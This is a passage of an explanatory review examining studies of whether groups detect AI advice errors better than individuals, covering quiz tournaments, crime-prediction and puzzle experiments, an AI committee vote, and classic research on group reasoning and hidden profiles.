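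So the players needed a way to tell the 25 bad cases from the 184 good ones. The AI's agreement couldn't help because it was present in all of them, but the explanations sometimes could. The team that abandoned Magicarp's answer was in this position and resolved it by comparing citations. The five cases in the table's first row, where the team and both AIs had the same wrong answer, also suggest that explanations can help. The researchers count these cases as missed opportunities only if the right answer appeared somewhere in an AI's output, so it must have been in the text of an explanation. The teams changed their answer in four of the five.

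The tournament can't show how much the agreement itself persuaded anyone, because some questions are likely to lead both the players and an AI to the same wrong answer. Controlled experiments on agreement among AIs are a better test of how much agreement persuades people.

### Which explanations teams chose

The researchers also studied how the explanations players believe differ from the ones they should believe. They measured 57 features of each explanation, including its length, its use of quotation marks and how many words it shared with the question. GPT-4o scored eight of them, such as how well the explanation understood the question and how coherent its reasoning was. The researchers then tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and which of two explanations the team preferred.

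Understanding of the question predicted a right answer with 76% accuracy, and coherent reasoning did so with 72%. Neither predicted the players' choices well. Quotation marks (70%) and the explanation's similarity to the question in wording and meaning (66%) were better predictors of those choices. Evidence grounding, or citing specific clues from the question, was the only feature among the ten best predictors of both right answers and players' choices.

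The two sets of figures are hard to compare, so they are weak evidence that the players fell for appearances. The AIs were right 59% of the time, so always guessing "right" would score 59%, which makes 76% a moderate improvement. The test of correctness used 3,720 explanations, while the test of the players' preferences used 90. With only 90 choices, the 70% for quotation marks is well above the 50% expected by chance, but the 58% for evidence grounding could easily be luck. Evidence grounding also ranks only ninth on the players' list.

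GPT-4o may also have had an unfair advantage. It could probably answer many of the questions itself, so it could mark an explanation down simply because the answer was wrong. Players who don't know the answer can't do that. They can hardly judge whether an AI has understood a question they don't fully understand themselves, but they can see whether it has quoted a clue.

Players therefore have some reason to rely on quotations. Fok and Weld argued that explanations help when people can check them, and players can check a quoted clue against their own memory. But the quotation proves only that the AI has found the clue, and the AI may still go wrong after that, as RodeRunner did.

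Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues, and Gor and colleagues recommend designing explanations that do this. But their evidence is observational, since they did not randomly assign teams to see explanations with citations, explanations without them, or no explanation. AIs that cite clues well may be better overall, or the clues may have been easier to use on those questions. Adding quotations to every explanation might make players switch more often without helping them judge when to switch.

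### Muting an AI

In the quick-fire phase, teams could judge an AI only by its record because they had no explanation from it. The AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes, compared with 20.0% for people.

Teams decided whether to mute an AI based mostly on its recent accuracy. They also muted up to 30% more often on difficult topics such as music and spatial reasoning, and tended to leave the AIs on for literature and military history, where the AIs did well. A muted AI still gave advice on bonus questions, so a team could mute an AI that buzzed too early without losing that advice.

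Muting helped eight of the nine teams. Together they gained 79% of the extra points they could have had with perfect knowledge of the questions and the AIs' answers. The ninth team was strong and muted too readily, so it lost some right answers. These are estimates, because when an AI buzzes in with a wrong answer, nobody can know whether a player would have got the question right.

Teams muted the AI at the best moment in only 9% of cases. They muted it too late in 73% and too early in 18%, and the early mutes came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in a 20-question game. Muting early did more harm than muting late, since a team that lost patience after a couple of bad answers went without the AI's help for half the game. Gor and colleagues also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which doesn't fit their other figures. If 18% of mutes came 9.8 questions early and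 the rest were on time or late, the average can't be more than 1.8 questions early.

They suggest letting teams switch an AI off by topic instead of for the whole game, which matches how the players already seemed to think about the AIs. This option would also reduce the harm from a hasty decision, although the tournament did not test it.

### Learning which AI to believe

Players quickly learned which AIs performed well. At the in-person event, the order in which teams picked AIs closely matched the AIs' performance (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match). The match was looser online (0.57), perhaps because players in the same room shared what they knew about the AIs between games. Each event had only eight AIs, so the difference may mean little. Players shared some of this knowledge in discussions, as when one advised, "trust System 1, not System 7, bro".

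The teams also got better at using advice. Wrong answers on bonus questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. When the two AIs disagreed, teams went from picking the right one 27.1% of the time to 87.5% (75.0% in the May version). Gor and colleagues argue that this rules out blind deference, which would have kept the figure near 50%.

The improvement doesn't establish that players learned to read explanations. Each round had questions on a different theme, so some rounds may have been easier to judge. The weaker teams were also out by the last rounds, which were knockout games. Players could also have improved just by remembering which AI had been right before, without paying more attention to what it wrote. The first-round figure of 27.1% is oddly low. It is much worse than a coin toss, which suggests difficult questions or very few cases.

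Teams that were better at trivia weren't necessarily better at using AI. Teams of middling ability best balanced keeping their own answers with giving them up, while one strong team kept too many wrong answers and one weak team gave up too many right ones. However, the paper also reports that highly skilled players judged the AIs better than less skilled players did. Nine teams are too few to settle whether skill at trivia helps people use AI well.

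The laboratory scheduled a second tournament for June 2026. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026*, the invitation to players, described clues that could include photographs, maps and scientific figures. Pictures may give people more ways to catch an AI's mistakes, because any player can look at a map and see that the AI has misread it.

### When nobody in the group is an expert

The trivia players knew a great deal and read short explanations. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) studied people with neither advantage, asking 43 people with little knowledge of AI to make sense of a system that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. A company developed the system for Austria's public employment agency, which never put it into live use. Twelve participants worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups of three to five.

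The explanations were 36 printed sheets, each answering one question about the system, such as who operates it or how much each personal detail counts. They described how the system worked in general, and the researchers planted no errors in them. The study therefore tests how well people working together understand explanations, which they must do before they can find flaws in them.

Participants first applied what they had read to Harald, a fictional job-seeker. They answered four questions, such as whether Harald could change the data stored about him and whether the system would rate his chances as high, medium or low. On average, people working alone got about 3.2 questions right, and members of groups about 2.2. They differed most clearly on Harald's chances. Many of the people working alone calculated his exact score, while all of the groups made an educated guess.

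Group G came close to calculating Harald's score. One member looked for the sheet with "this terrible matrix" of weightings. Another said she needed an exact value and asked how to calculate it. The others reasoned from a different job-seeker's score that Harald must be above 25%, agreed that this was roughly right, and moved on. She asked again and still got no answer. The exact weightings were on a more detailed sheet, which a person working alone could have requested and studied without interruption.

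Psychologists call it process loss when a group achieves less than its members could. Schmude and colleagues saw several forms of it. People lost their train of thought when others spoke, or lost track of what they had read. Some groups divided up the sheets, which saved time but, as one member complained, left each person with only part of the information. People working alone often read a whole category of sheets in one go, which groups almost never did. Some of them read as many sheets as a whole group or more, even though the median group had several readers.

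Social factors also mattered, and people in the more successful discussions tended to know and trust one another. The two groups of job-seekers, the people such a system would score, struggled most. When one member said of the calculation, "I'm too stupid for that", nobody in her group helped her with it. All five members of Group H, who were job trainers and managers, answered every question correctly. They found the relevant information together and correctly guessed Harald's chances.

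Discussing an explanation can also make people feel they understand it when they can't apply it. In Group B, one member thanked another for working out the "math problem" and helping the group see the system's weak points. He got three of the four questions right, while the member who thanked him got one. Schmude and colleagues use an exchange in Group C to illustrate shared understanding, in which members asked questions, explained and agreed on an interpretation. The group's three members got one, two and one of the four questions right.

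The comparison between groups and individuals is not fair, however. People working alone had 40 minutes to read and answer, while groups had 30, because the researchers set aside another ten for a group decision. Eleven of the twelve people working alone had been to university, compared with about half of the group members. Among university-educated participants, the gap shrinks to roughly 2.8 against 3.2. With so few people and no random assignment, even that gap could be due to who took part. The evidence that reading in a group is distracting comes more from the conversations than from the scores.

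Groups were more useful when they had to decide whether the agency should use the system at all. In Group B, three of the four members supported the system before they read the explanations. Then one of the three noticed that it favoured men and counted caring duties only against women, and he told the others he was now firmly against it. Another member called these "strong arguments", and all four voted no. Only one person needed to spot the problem, because he could show the others the sheet.

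In Group A, by contrast, three of the four members opposed the system at the start, but all four voted for it in the anonymous ballot after the discussion. They had looked mostly at the sheets about data and paid little attention to the weightings that had alarmed Group B. They were retired and remarked that the system would not affect them. One argued that it was better than facing a counsellor who doesn't like you, and another said AI was coming whether they liked it or not. A third said, "I say 'yes' but I'm leaning towards 'no'", and the fourth agreed to vote yes but said he had not changed his mind and only wanted an overall solution.

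## Do groups catch more AI errors than individuals?

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), an aviation psychology study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared how two-person crews and people working alone responded to the same automation errors. Crews were just as likely as individuals to follow a wrong automated instruction that contradicted their other information, and just as likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to flag.

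Two newer experiments found opposite effects. Groups followed wrong advice more often than individuals when predicting crime, but were misled less often when solving logic puzzles.

### Predicting who will reoffend

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 crowdworkers to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race, past crimes and current charge. They also saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and the other 233 worked in 92 groups that talked by anonymous text chat. All members of a group had to choose the same prediction before the group could move on.

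Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned what happened to each, so they knew the algorithm was often wrong. They then judged six more without feedback, for a bonus of 40 cents per right answer. The algorithm was right on only 56.7% of the 30 cases from which the researchers drew these six. In a pilot study, people without the algorithm were right on 47.5%.

| | Individuals | Groups |
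|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right advice | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with wrong advice | 53% | 68% |
| Overall accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The groups agreed with the algorithm more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The groups were also no better at telling good advice from bad. They agreed with right advice 8 percentage points more often than with wrong advice, compared with 10 points for individuals.

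Whether this extra agreement helps depends on how often the AI is right. Groups scored 13 points higher than individuals when the algorithm was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, so they do better overall if it is right more than about 54% of the time. This algorithm was barely above that threshold. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, groups would score about 67% and individuals about 60%, though groups would still be worse at catching the AI's errors.

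One apparent advantage of groups was that their members were more confident than individuals when correctly overruling the algorithm (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale, p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups overruled the algorithm when one member felt sure it was wrong. But groups also overruled wrong advice less often than individuals did, so they may have been more confident because they overruled it only in the clearer cases.

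Groups were also more evenly accurate across Black and White defendants than individuals were. In this set of cases, the algorithm wrongly predicted reoffending for 44% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11% of the White defendants who did not. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for White defendants, while the gap for groups was less than 2 points. However, this accuracy gap was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals reliably differed.

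### "Let's just go with the machine"

The chat logs help explain why groups agreed with the algorithm so often. Many discussions opened with its prediction. One person began, "I agree with the machine prediction." Some people cited it to support an opinion they already held, and some groups used it to settle disagreements. In one group, one member thought a man charged with stealing a car might reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then offered to go along with whatever the others thought.

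A single objection could also lead a group to reject the algorithm's prediction. One member opened a discussion by saying that the case "could go either way" and that the algorithm predicted reoffending. Another disagreed with the prediction because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. The other two members immediately accepted this argument.

The chatroom may have encouraged people to start with the algorithm's prediction, because the first message always came from a "risk analysis bot" that repeated it. Individuals had no chatroom, so groups saw the prediction one more time. This reminder, rather than the members' discussion, could explain some of the extra agreement.

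Tie-breaking could also account for much of the difference. The researchers planned groups of three, but people dropped out or went idle, and 43 of the 92 groups ended up as pairs. A pair that disagrees has no majority. If each member answered as the individuals did, groups of three followed the majority, and divided pairs followed the AI, a pair would reject wrong advice only when both members did. Individuals rejected it 47% of the time, so both members of a pair would do so 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47). The pair would follow wrong advice the other 78% of the time, compared with 54% for a group of three. Across all 92 groups, that comes to 65%, close to the 68% that Chiang and colleagues observed. Under the same assumptions, groups would agree with right advice 77% of the time, and they did so 76% of the time.

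This calculation assumes that members form their opinions independently, which is not quite true of people reading the same profile. But it shows that groups could agree with an AI more often without anyone finding it more convincing. Comparing the pairs with the groups of three would be a good test of this explanation, since the pairs should have followed the algorithm much more often than the groups of three.

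One exploratory result counts against the idea that groups mainly used the algorithm to break ties. A few days before the main experiment, every participant judged eight defendants alone. Chiang and colleagues used those answers to measure how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge swayed each person. They called a group diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in broadly opposite directions. The 13 diverse groups agreed with the algorithm 60% of the time, and the other 79 groups 75% of the time (p = 0.033). If the algorithm was mainly a tiebreaker, the diverse groups should have followed it more, because their members presumably disagreed more often.

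The diverse groups may have found more reasons to doubt the algorithm, but their doubts didn't make them reliably more accurate. Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into the result because there were only 13 such groups. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, a review of work on groups that include AI, Cui and Yasseri (2024) conclude that diversity's effect on a group depends on the task and on how its members interact.

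### Solving logic puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave master's students 19 logic puzzles and what looked like a chatbot, but the researchers had scripted its answers and explanations. It answered the first nine puzzles correctly to win the students' trust, then got six of the last ten wrong. Its overall accuracy was 68.4%, which the researchers considered generous for language models before GPT-4o. Current models are far better at such puzzles.

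Every student spent a minute on each puzzle alone and recorded a private answer. Then 22 students consulted the AI by themselves for two minutes, while the others worked face to face in groups of four. Some groups saw the AI's answer immediately and had two minutes to discuss it. The rest discussed the puzzle for one minute, agreed on an answer, and then had a minute with the AI's advice. The paper's text mentions six groups, but its averages and test statistics fit seven, with three that saw the advice first and four that discussed first.

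| | Members' own answers, combined | After discussion without AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that saw the advice first | 57.9% | | 78.9% |
| Groups that discussed first | 50.0% | 57.9% | 75.0% |
| Individuals with AI | | | 69.1% |

The researchers combined the members' own answers by giving more weight to the more confident ones. Individuals ended up with almost the same score as the AI, while both kinds of group did better. Natali and colleagues also report that groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer after seeing wrong advice.

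The evidence for these differences is weak. The groups' lead over the AI could be due to chance (p = 0.109 for groups that saw the advice first and 0.300 for the others), and so could their lead over individuals. All the groups combined gave 102 right answers out of 133, and the individuals gave 289 out of 418. A simple test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.09, but it exaggerates the evidence because it treats every answer as independent.

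The finding that groups were misled less often is based on even fewer decisions. Seven groups each received six wrong answers from the AI, which makes 42 decisions, and the measure counts only those in which the group had started out right. The high final scores also do not show that groups usually resisted bad advice. If the groups got every puzzle right when the AI was right, they could have reached their total with only 11 correct answers in the 42 decisions where the AI was wrong, and been wrong in the other 31 (74%).

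Natali and colleagues' figures suggest that AI advice helped more than talking to peers, although their abstract says that talking to peers appears to be "the most powerful booster of human performance". In the groups that discussed first, a minute of discussion corrected a net six answers out of 76. Seeing the AI's advice and discussing for another minute corrected a net 13 more. The advice probably accounts for much of the second gain, although some of it could have come from the extra minute.

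### Should the group see the advice first?

Groups that saw the advice before their discussion finished four points ahead of groups that discussed first, a difference of less than one puzzle per group. However, they had already been eight points ahead before any discussion or advice. The groups that discussed first improved more, by 25 points compared with 21, so which order looks better depends on whether one compares final scores or improvements.

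Groups that saw the AI's advice at the start also had two minutes to discuss it, while those that first worked on the puzzle without it had only one. Natali and colleagues suggest that groups become attached to an answer once they have agreed on it and then dismiss the AI's advice. But the groups that saw the advice later may instead have lacked time to work through a second line of reasoning. To separate the effects of order and time, both kinds of group would need equal time with the advice.

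Natali and colleagues report that groups that discussed first were less likely to give up right answers for wrong advice and more likely to reject right advice. That is plausible, but the comparison uses different starting points: the agreed answer for groups that discussed first, and a weighted combination of members' private answers for the others. If those private answers pointed to the right solution and the discussion then went wrong, the mistake would be counted as the AI's influence, even though the members might have made it without the AI.

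*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams did a prediction task with advice from an algorithm. Teams adopted the advice more readily when they received it early, and this generally improved their decisions. But they also put less effort into working out together how the facts of the case related to the outcome. When the algorithm was poor, relying on it more and thinking less made their decisions worse. Early advice can therefore be useful when a team has good grounds to trust the AI, but it leaves the team less prepared for the AI's mistakes.

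### An AI with an equal vote

In both experiments, the AI gave advice and people decided. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) instead gave the AI a vote. Each of their ten committees had two English teachers from China and an AI that spoke in a synthetic voice on a video call. The committees ranked three essays by American schoolchildren. Members read the essays alone, shared their rankings, discussed them for up to 15 minutes and voted. A language model supplied the AI's scores and the sentences it quoted to justify them, while a hidden researcher chose when the AI spoke and which kind of question it answered.

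The AI contributed little to the discussion. It asked a question only after about five seconds of silence, and it often couldn't respond to what the teachers had just said. One teacher said it had "no presence". When two teachers disagreed about whether an essay was off-topic and asked the AI for help, it could only list sentences it had identified as important.

Yet nine of the ten committees ended up with the ranking the AI had first proposed. In the tenth, the teachers got the AI to change its ranking. Seven of the 11 teachers who had started with a different ranking switched to the AI's.

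These numbers overstate how persuasive the AI was. In eight committees, at least one teacher already agreed with the AI before the discussion, which gave its ranking two votes out of three. If everyone had voted at the start, the AI would have won eight times instead of nine. The teachers who switched often credited their colleague, who had made the better arguments.

The AI's agreement still added to the pressure on teachers in the minority. One said she had still disagreed after hearing her colleague, but when she saw that the AI's ranking was the same, "I doubted myself". In seven committees, one teacher disagreed with both a colleague and the AI. Five of these teachers adopted the majority's ranking, and the other two moved closer to it. No committees worked without an AI ranking, so it is unclear how many of the seven would have given way to the colleague alone.

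The quotations in the AI's explanations were accurate, but they also gave some teachers a false idea of how it worked. The model combined information from every sentence in an essay, but its explanations always quoted individual sentences, so these teachers concluded that it ignored the essay as a whole. One teacher worried that it would reward weak students who memorised a few impressive phrases.

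Essay rankings have no right answer, so Zheng and colleagues couldn't measure whether the committees caught more errors than individuals. Their study shows that an AI can affect a decision even when it contributes little to the discussion. Eight of the 20 teachers supported giving the AI an equal vote, and five strongly opposed the idea.

### Why the results conflict

The two experiments that compared groups with individuals differed in almost every respect.

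| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict whether a defendant will reoffend | Solve a logic puzzle |
| Groups | Two or three strangers in a text chat | Four students in a room |
| Private answer before the advice | No | Yes |
| Accuracy of the AI | 56.7% | 68.4% |
| What counts as being misled | Agreeing with wrong advice | Giving up a right answer after wrong advice |

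The task is probably part of the explanation. In one puzzle, participants had to choose which of five pairs of numbers to discard: 11:22, 01:11, 15:51, 16:61 or 22:54. The best answer seems to be 16:61, the only pair that can't be a time of day, though 22:54 is tempting because it uses three different digits while each of the others uses only two. Once one member notices that 16:61 can't be a time, the others can quickly check this, whatever the AI recommends. But nobody can demonstrate from a profile that a particular defendant will reoffend, so a member who doubts the algorithm can offer only an opinion. Even so, discussion without the AI improved the puzzle groups' accuracy by only eight points, so they can't have found many such decisive arguments in a minute.

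The private answers probably mattered too. Before the puzzle groups saw the AI's advice, they already had up to four answers that it could not have influenced. A member with the right answer had written it down and had a reason to mention it. In the crime study, everyone saw the algorithm's prediction before forming a view, so a member who might otherwise have disagreed may never have thought to. But the students who worked alone on the puzzles also gave an initial answer, so committing to one can't by itself explain why groups beat individuals. Any benefit over individuals would have to come from having several independent answers to compare.

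Both experiments required groups to settle on a single answer, so the need for consensus can't by itself explain why their results conflict. It may have done more harm in the crime study, which had only two options. Whenever members disagreed, one side already agreed with the AI, and accepting the AI's answer was an easy way to end the argument. With four or more options, two members can choose different answers and both disagree with the AI.

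The AI's accuracy affects the scores more than it affects the number of errors groups caught. The crime groups followed a weak algorithm and gained little, while the puzzle groups had a better AI and gained a lot. The puzzle groups may have outscored individuals partly by accepting more correct advice, in which case their higher scores are poor evidence that they were better at noticing mistakes.

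The studies also used different measures. Chiang and colleagues did not record initial answers, so their 68% includes cases where the group would have made the same mistake without the algorithm. Their pilot study gives a rough idea of how common such cases were. People who never saw the algorithm's predictions agreed with them 42.3% of the time and were right 47.5% of the time. These figures imply that they made the same mistake as the algorithm in about 44% of the cases it got wrong.

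*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate reliance without initial answers: divide the change the advice produced by the share of people who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Applying this method to the averages from the crime study suggests that individuals accepted about 16% of the wrong advice they would have disagreed with, and groups about 43%. These estimates are crude because the method is meant for individual cases and the pilot included no groups. But like the original figures, they are higher for groups, so the choice of measure alone is unlikely to explain why the studies conflict.

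A bigger problem is that Chiang and colleagues did not test groups without the algorithm. Discussion alone might have led groups to some of the same wrong predictions as the algorithm, for instance if members reinforced each other's assumptions about people with long criminal records. These errors would look like reliance on the AI even if the AI had no effect.

On balance, the crime study is better evidence because it had 92 groups, while the puzzle study had seven. But its results apply to strangers who all see the advice at the start, can't prove who is right and must agree before moving on. The puzzle study gives some reason to expect better results from people who think first and can check each other's reasoning, but it is too small to establish this.

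No one seems to have directly replicated either experiment with a current chatbot. Recent research on individuals suggests that groups would have plenty of errors to catch. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people working alone on puzzles with tempting wrong answers could choose whether to consult a chatbot. When they consulted it, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time and its right answers over 90%.

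The largest recent experiment on teams and error detection can't show whether a team would find more errors than one researcher with the same AI, because nobody in it worked alone. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) randomly assigned 288 social scientists to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results and find coding errors in them. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let it lead with minimal supervision. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than those it led, but no better than teams without it.

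## Why does discussion sometimes correct an error and sometimes spread it?

Discussion can correct an error only if someone has the right answer or the missing fact, mentions it, and convinces the others that it is right. Psychologists worked out much of what helps and hinders this long before groups could consult an AI. Their findings suggest why students solving puzzles might resist wrong advice better than strangers predicting crime, and show how a group can weigh everything its members say and still settle on the wrong answer.

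### Answers that people can prove

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin separated problems whose answers people can show to be right, such as sums and logic puzzles, from judgements, such as which candidate to support. In 1986 he and Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable. The group's members must agree on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic. They must have enough information to solve the problem. Members who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

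When a task meets these conditions, groups often adopt the answer of a single member who has understood the problem, even if everyone else started out wrong. Psychologists call this "truth wins". On matters of judgement, groups usually adopt the majority's view.

The best-known demonstration uses a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In a standard version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E and 4, or only E. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E would break the rule and so would a vowel behind the 7, while no letter behind the 4 could break it.

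Moshman and Geil (1998) compared people who tackled this puzzle alone with people who discussed it in small groups. According to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* by Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), 10% to 20% solved it alone and 70% to 80% in groups. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) and from 20% to 63% in Mercier and colleagues (2016).

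"Truth wins" may not fully explain the largest of these gains. If 15% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a random group of five has a 56% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.85⁵). Groups of that size that succeed 70% of the time must sometimes find an answer that no member had at the start. For instance, one person might see that the 4 is useless and another that the 7 matters. Moshman and Geil attributed the improvement to people reasoning together rather than to imitation or pressure.

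Groups may be slightly better at rejecting wrong answers than at finding right ones. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared groups of four with sets of four people working separately, all trying to infer a hidden rule from evidence. The groups matched the second-best of the four individuals at finding the correct rule, and the best at avoiding rules that didn't fit the evidence. This is encouraging for teams that need to catch an AI's mistakes, but only where they have evidence that can refute the AI's answer.

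### Arguments against confidence

People who solve a puzzle tend to be more confident than people who don't, so groups might simply follow whoever sounds most certain. If so, "truth wins" would offer little protection against a colleague or an AI that was confident but wrong.

To test this, Trouche and colleagues first gave 42 students three short problems, including a well-known one in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. After answering, each student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident that person had been. Students switched answers in 18 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and read an argument for the right answer, and in none of the 35 cases where they were right and read an argument for a wrong one.

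The researchers then recruited 215 people online to solve a harder problem. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answered that it can't be determined, because they didn't know whether Linda was married. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

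Among the 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 39% changed their minds after reading a single argument for the right answer. The more confident half were no harder to persuade than the less confident half (42% and 36% switched, a difference that could be due to chance). None of the 19 people who had understood the problem gave up their answer.

In a follow-up that bears more directly on flawed explanations, the researchers changed the question so that "cannot be determined" became the right answer, then showed people the same argument for "yes", which no longer worked. Only one of the 26 people who had the right answer was persuaded by it, so the wording alone evidently hadn't persuaded people before. The bird experts did much worse when they saw three matching photographs of the wrong species, but they couldn't test the photographs by logic, whereas everyone who resisted the bad argument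 could test it that way.

Face-to-face discussion gave confident members a better chance to sway their groups. Ninety-eight Swiss students tried the problem alone and then in groups of three to five, and their success rate rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups with at least one member who had solved it alone adopted the right answer, even though someone else was the most confident member in four of them. This count excludes one group that had a solver but rejected "yes" because a widow or someone in a civil union might be neither married nor unmarried, a response the researchers reasonably found hard to classify.

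Confidence had more influence on one of the three arithmetic problems that Trouche and colleagues gave to ten-year-olds, a question about a stamp collector who bought and sold at different prices. Only eight of the 13 groups in which a child had found the right answer settled on it, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two problems. In four of the 13 groups, the children who were right were less confident on average than those who were wrong, and only one of these four groups ended up right. The researchers suggest that some children understood the problem but found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

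Adults can have the same difficulty. In an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997), which Trouche and colleagues describe, pairs worked on easy mathematics problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of 12 pairs gave that partner's answer. Aramovich and Larson (2013) found that groups can get such problems wrong partly because a member who alone has the right answer but isn't sure of it often doesn't share it. An AI that supports the wrong answer might well make that member even less likely to speak up, though neither experiment included an AI.

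### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also choose wrongly when none of its members has made a mistake. In a hidden profile, the members together have the facts that point to the best option, but each member's share of those facts favors a worse one. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, created this situation with three invented candidates for student president.

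Candidate A was the best of the three, with eight good points and four bad ones. B and C each had four good points and four bad ones. In some groups of four people, every member read everything. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and every member got a different pair. The members could have put together the full list of A's points by telling one another what they had read, and the researchers warned them that their information might differ.

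When everyone had all the facts, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups when the facts were divided among members. In the version that made B look best, discussion increased the share of members who privately preferred B from 61% to 75%.

Stasser and Titus explain this as biased sampling. People mention only some of what they know, and a fact that four people have read is more likely to come up than one that only one person has read. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. Both habits favoured B here. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, lists further causes from the research, including that people have too many facts to remember and best recall those that support their own preference.

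The groups' starting preferences predicted most of the outcomes. A candidate with a majority at the start won in 30 of 31 groups. All seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts had at least two members who favoured A from the beginning. A lone supporter of A never won over the group, whereas one person who has solved a logic problem often does. Even when the researchers created disagreement by dividing the facts so that some members leaned towards B and others towards C, the groups rarely chose A.

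The experiment did not involve AI, but it suggests how shared AI advice could affect a group. Everyone sees the advice and its explanation, so the group is likely to discuss them, and several people can confirm what they read. Only one person may know the fact that shows the advice is wrong. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tendency to rely more on information that others confirm, which would make the problem worse.

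According to *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they think the problem has a provable answer. That belief would give people a reason to keep looking for missing facts instead of comparing preferences.

### How shared advice lines up mistakes

People can catch one another's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose three people each get one case in five wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong in 10.4% of cases and all three in 0.8%.

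Now suppose all three see advice from an AI that is wrong one time in five. Each person errs in 10% of cases when the AI is right and 60% when it is wrong, so each still gets one case in five wrong overall. But the majority is now wrong in 15.2% of cases, and all three are wrong in 4.4%, more than five times as often as before. This happens without any discussion, because the shared advice makes their mistakes fall on the same cases more often.

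What happens once the AI is wrong depends on how the group combines its members' views. Let *q* be the probability that a member follows the wrong advice. If three members decide independently and take a vote, the group follows it when all three do (*q*³) or when exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*)

Subtracting *q* leaves *q*(2*q* − 1)(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is between one half and one. Voting therefore makes a group more likely than an individual to follow wrong advice that misleads most people, and less likely to follow advice that misleads only a minority. The Condorcet jury theorem rests on the same arithmetic. *Collective Wisdom* summarises the theorem in its more familiar, hopeful form, in which a majority of jurors is more reliable than any one of them if jurors are more often right than wrong.

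Under "truth wins", a single member who resists wrong advice can persuade the others, so the group follows it only if all three members do, which has probability *q*³.

| Each member follows wrong advice | Three members vote | Truth wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 53% | 54.5% | 14.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 51.2% |

The middle row uses the rate for individuals in the crime-prediction experiment. The groups in that experiment actually followed wrong advice 68% of the time, which neither "truth wins" nor voting explains.

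The calculation treats every group as a trio, although almost half were pairs. With the actual mix of pairs and trios, "truth wins" predicts 21% instead of 14.9%. If divided pairs had let the algorithm decide, the prediction for voting would rise to 65%, as noted earlier. Pairs may also work less well in general. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) found that groups of three, four and five needed fewer attempts than pairs to solve code-breaking puzzles, and that these larger groups did about equally well.

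The cases also differed in difficulty, so the rate at which people followed the wrong advice could have varied widely around the 53% average. Suppose it was 20% on half the cases and 86% on the rest. "Truth wins" would then predict 32%, about twice as much as before, while voting would predict 52.5%. But differences in difficulty alone can't get three independent voters to 68%. With an average of 53%, the highest they could reach is just under 60%, if nobody followed the advice on some cases and three quarters of people followed it on all the others. Something else must have pushed the groups towards the algorithm.

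A larger group wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos found that smaller crowds did better than larger ones when experts faced mostly easy questions and a few that fooled most of them (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?*, 2018). The biologists Kao and Couzin found something similar, and Couzin told PsyPost that a group that grows too large can rely too much on information its members have in common.

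### Four ways to end up with the AI's answer

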